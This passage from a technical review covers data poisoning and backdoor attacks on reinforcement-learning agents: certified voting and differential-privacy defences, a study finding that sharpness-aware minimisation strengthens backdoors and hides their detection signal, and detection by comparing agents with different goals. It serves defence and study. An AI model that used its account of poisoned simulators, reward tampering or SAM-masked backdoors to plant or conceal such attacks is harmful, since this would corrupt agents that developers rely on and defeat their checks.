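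The tests use new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks. The bandit test tasks are almost certainly unseen, because the average rewards can take any value between 0 and 1. The grid has only 600 ways to place two different goals, so a new draw could repeat a training task. The bandit results are therefore clearer evidence that the protection extends to new tasks, though only to tasks from the same distribution.

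The method also depends on clean training data. When the researchers replaced 30% of the correct answers with the second-best action, regret under attack rose from 24.2 to 41.2. A poisoned simulator that supplied both the tasks and the answers could presumably do more harm, but the researchers did not test one.

### Guarantees for stored datasets

Neither of these defences comes with a guarantee. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) presented the first method for computing a guarantee for offline reinforcement learning. The developer divides the stored episodes into groups, trains a separate policy on each group, and lets the policies vote on every action. An episode's group depends only on that episode, so altering one episode does not move any others to a different group.

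Adding or removing an episode affects one group, and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading action to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2. The chosen action therefore stays the same after $K$ changes if the original lead was more than $2K$. Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to drive on. Nine changes leave at least 26 votes for braking and at most 24 against, so the guarantee covers nine changes. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so the guarantee covers four replacements.

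The argument also works in reverse. If the developer's data already contain up to nine changes, the original data would have led to the same action. The attacker therefore did not cause the action, though it may still be a bad one.

Wu and colleagues also compute a lower bound on the total reward by searching through every sequence of actions that $K$ changes could produce. The number of sequences grows exponentially with episode length. The method requires an environment without randomness and a fixed start state, so each new start state requires another search.

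Combining the votes from several recent steps improved the guarantees in the Atari game Freeway, where the best action tends to stay the same from one step to the next. In Breakout and a highway driving task, single-step voting was often better.

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, removed several of these restrictions with differential privacy, a technique for training on sensitive data. Random noise during training limits how much a small number of records can affect the result. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy trained on clean data and $J(\tilde\pi)$ the return after up to $r$ changes, with all returns between 0 and $b$. Then

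$$J(\tilde\pi)\ \ge\ e^{-\epsilon}\big(J(\pi)-b\delta\big),$$

where $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ describe how strongly the noise hides $r$ changes. With $\epsilon=0.5$ and a negligible $\delta$, the poisoned policy keeps at least 61% of the clean return. The bound also holds for continuous actions and environments with randomness.

More noise gives a stronger guarantee but a worse policy. With DQN, the average clean score in Breakout fell from 385 to 321 at a medium noise level and to 268 at the highest.

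Liu and colleagues report that their method can guarantee at least half the original return in Freeway with 7.17% of the episodes poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The difference is partly due to dataset size. Their dataset has 976 episodes, and 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one episode, so the COPA figure must come from a much larger dataset. It is fairer to compare how many altered episodes an agent's decisions could withstand on average when both methods had similar scores without poisoning. With DQN, the averages in Freeway were 58.7 for the new method and 10.1 for COPA, but in Breakout they were only 7.6 and 6.6.

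Both papers consider one task at a time. COPA's reasoning could extend to a dataset that serves several goals, provided that the division into groups does not depend on the rewards. Changing $K$ shared episodes would then affect at most $K$ of the policies trained for each goal. But the vote's lead would differ between goals. If it were 20 for one goal and 6 for another, the guarantee would cover nine changed episodes for the first and two for the second, so a guarantee for both goals could cover only two.

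### Side effects of methods that keep networks adaptable

A neural network that trains for a long time on changing data gradually loses its ability to learn. In *Angel or Demon*, Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) examined how seven methods for preventing this loss of plasticity affect backdoors. Their 9,024 cases combine eight settings (the seven methods and no method), 47 backdoor tasks, four attacks (including TrojDRL, SleeperNets and UNIDOOR), three random seeds and two kinds of access. The attacker either plants the backdoor during the agent's original training or downloads a finished agent, retrains it and republishes it.

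The methods had little effect on backdoors planted during the original training, but larger effects on finished agents. Weight clipping, which limits the size of the network's parameters, reduced the attacks' success by an average of 17%, but it also reduced performance on the agent's own task by 20%.

Only sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) made backdoors more effective. SAM steers training towards parameters where small changes have little effect on the training loss. In three simulated robot tasks, retraining with SAM raised the attacks' success rate from 17.8% to 32.6%, and the agents' performance on their own tasks also rose. According to Ma and colleagues, SAM strengthens the gradients that create the backdoor and leads to parameters where later training is less likely to disturb it.

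They tested five combinations of methods in another 5,640 cases. In the robot tasks, three combinations that included SAM were more dangerous than SAM alone, with attack success rates of up to 41.8%, while combinations without SAM still weakened the backdoors. Methods that weaken a backdoor on their own can therefore strengthen it when combined with SAM. An attacker who does the retraining may also choose the methods, in which case weight clipping offers little protection.

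The study also suggests detecting backdoors by measuring how sharply the loss changes when the parameters change slightly, because planting a backdoor makes this sharpness much greater. The range of sharpness during training grew by 635% under attack, compared with 99% for the size of the parameters. However, normal sharpness varies between tasks and extra sharpness can have other causes, so developers cannot use a single threshold. SAM also removes almost all the extra sharpness, which would hide the backdoors that it strengthens.

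### Comparing agents with different goals

Developers could also look for a shared manipulation by comparing agents that have different goals. The door example shows how this might work, but there is no known published test of the idea, so the case for it rests on inference.

In that example, the route through the door takes 6 steps, the detours in tasks A, B and C take 8, 10 and 12, and D has no detour. Suppose the attacker tampers with the shared simulator so that each attempt to go through the door succeeds with probability 1/8 and otherwise wastes a step. The route through the door now takes 13 steps on average, so the agents in A, B and C learn to take their detours, while D's agent keeps trying the door until it gets through.

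All four agents still reach their goals, so a developer who checks only success rates will see nothing wrong. Unlike a full target policy, the partial rule only lengthens the agents' routes, and incomplete training could just as well have the same effect.

However, seeing three agents with different goals avoid the same door would suggest a common cause. If a normally trained agent had a 10% chance of missing its shortest route, and these chances were independent, all three agents would miss theirs only 0.1% of the time.

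A programming error or a door that really does stick would produce the same pattern as an attack. Calculating the best routes in the poisoned simulator would not help, because the detours are the best routes there. The developer would have to try the door in the real environment or in a simulator from another source. The agents' recent records might contain little evidence, because most agents have stopped using the door.

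Task D is the most useful for detection because its agent cannot avoid the door. Any change to the door that makes C's agent take its detour must also make D's route take more than 12 steps on average. A developer who knows that the route has six moves would notice the delay. Developers could include tasks whose agents must pass through the places they most want to check.

If the attacker changes only the rewards in task A, the other agents keep using the door, so A's agent stands out. If the attacker adds a penalty to a reward component that all four tasks share, the agents in A, B and C all avoid the door, as before. Testing the door would then reveal nothing, because it still works normally. The developer would have to compare the recorded rewards with the intended ones.

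A backdoor would be harder still to find this way, because the agents behave normally without the trigger.
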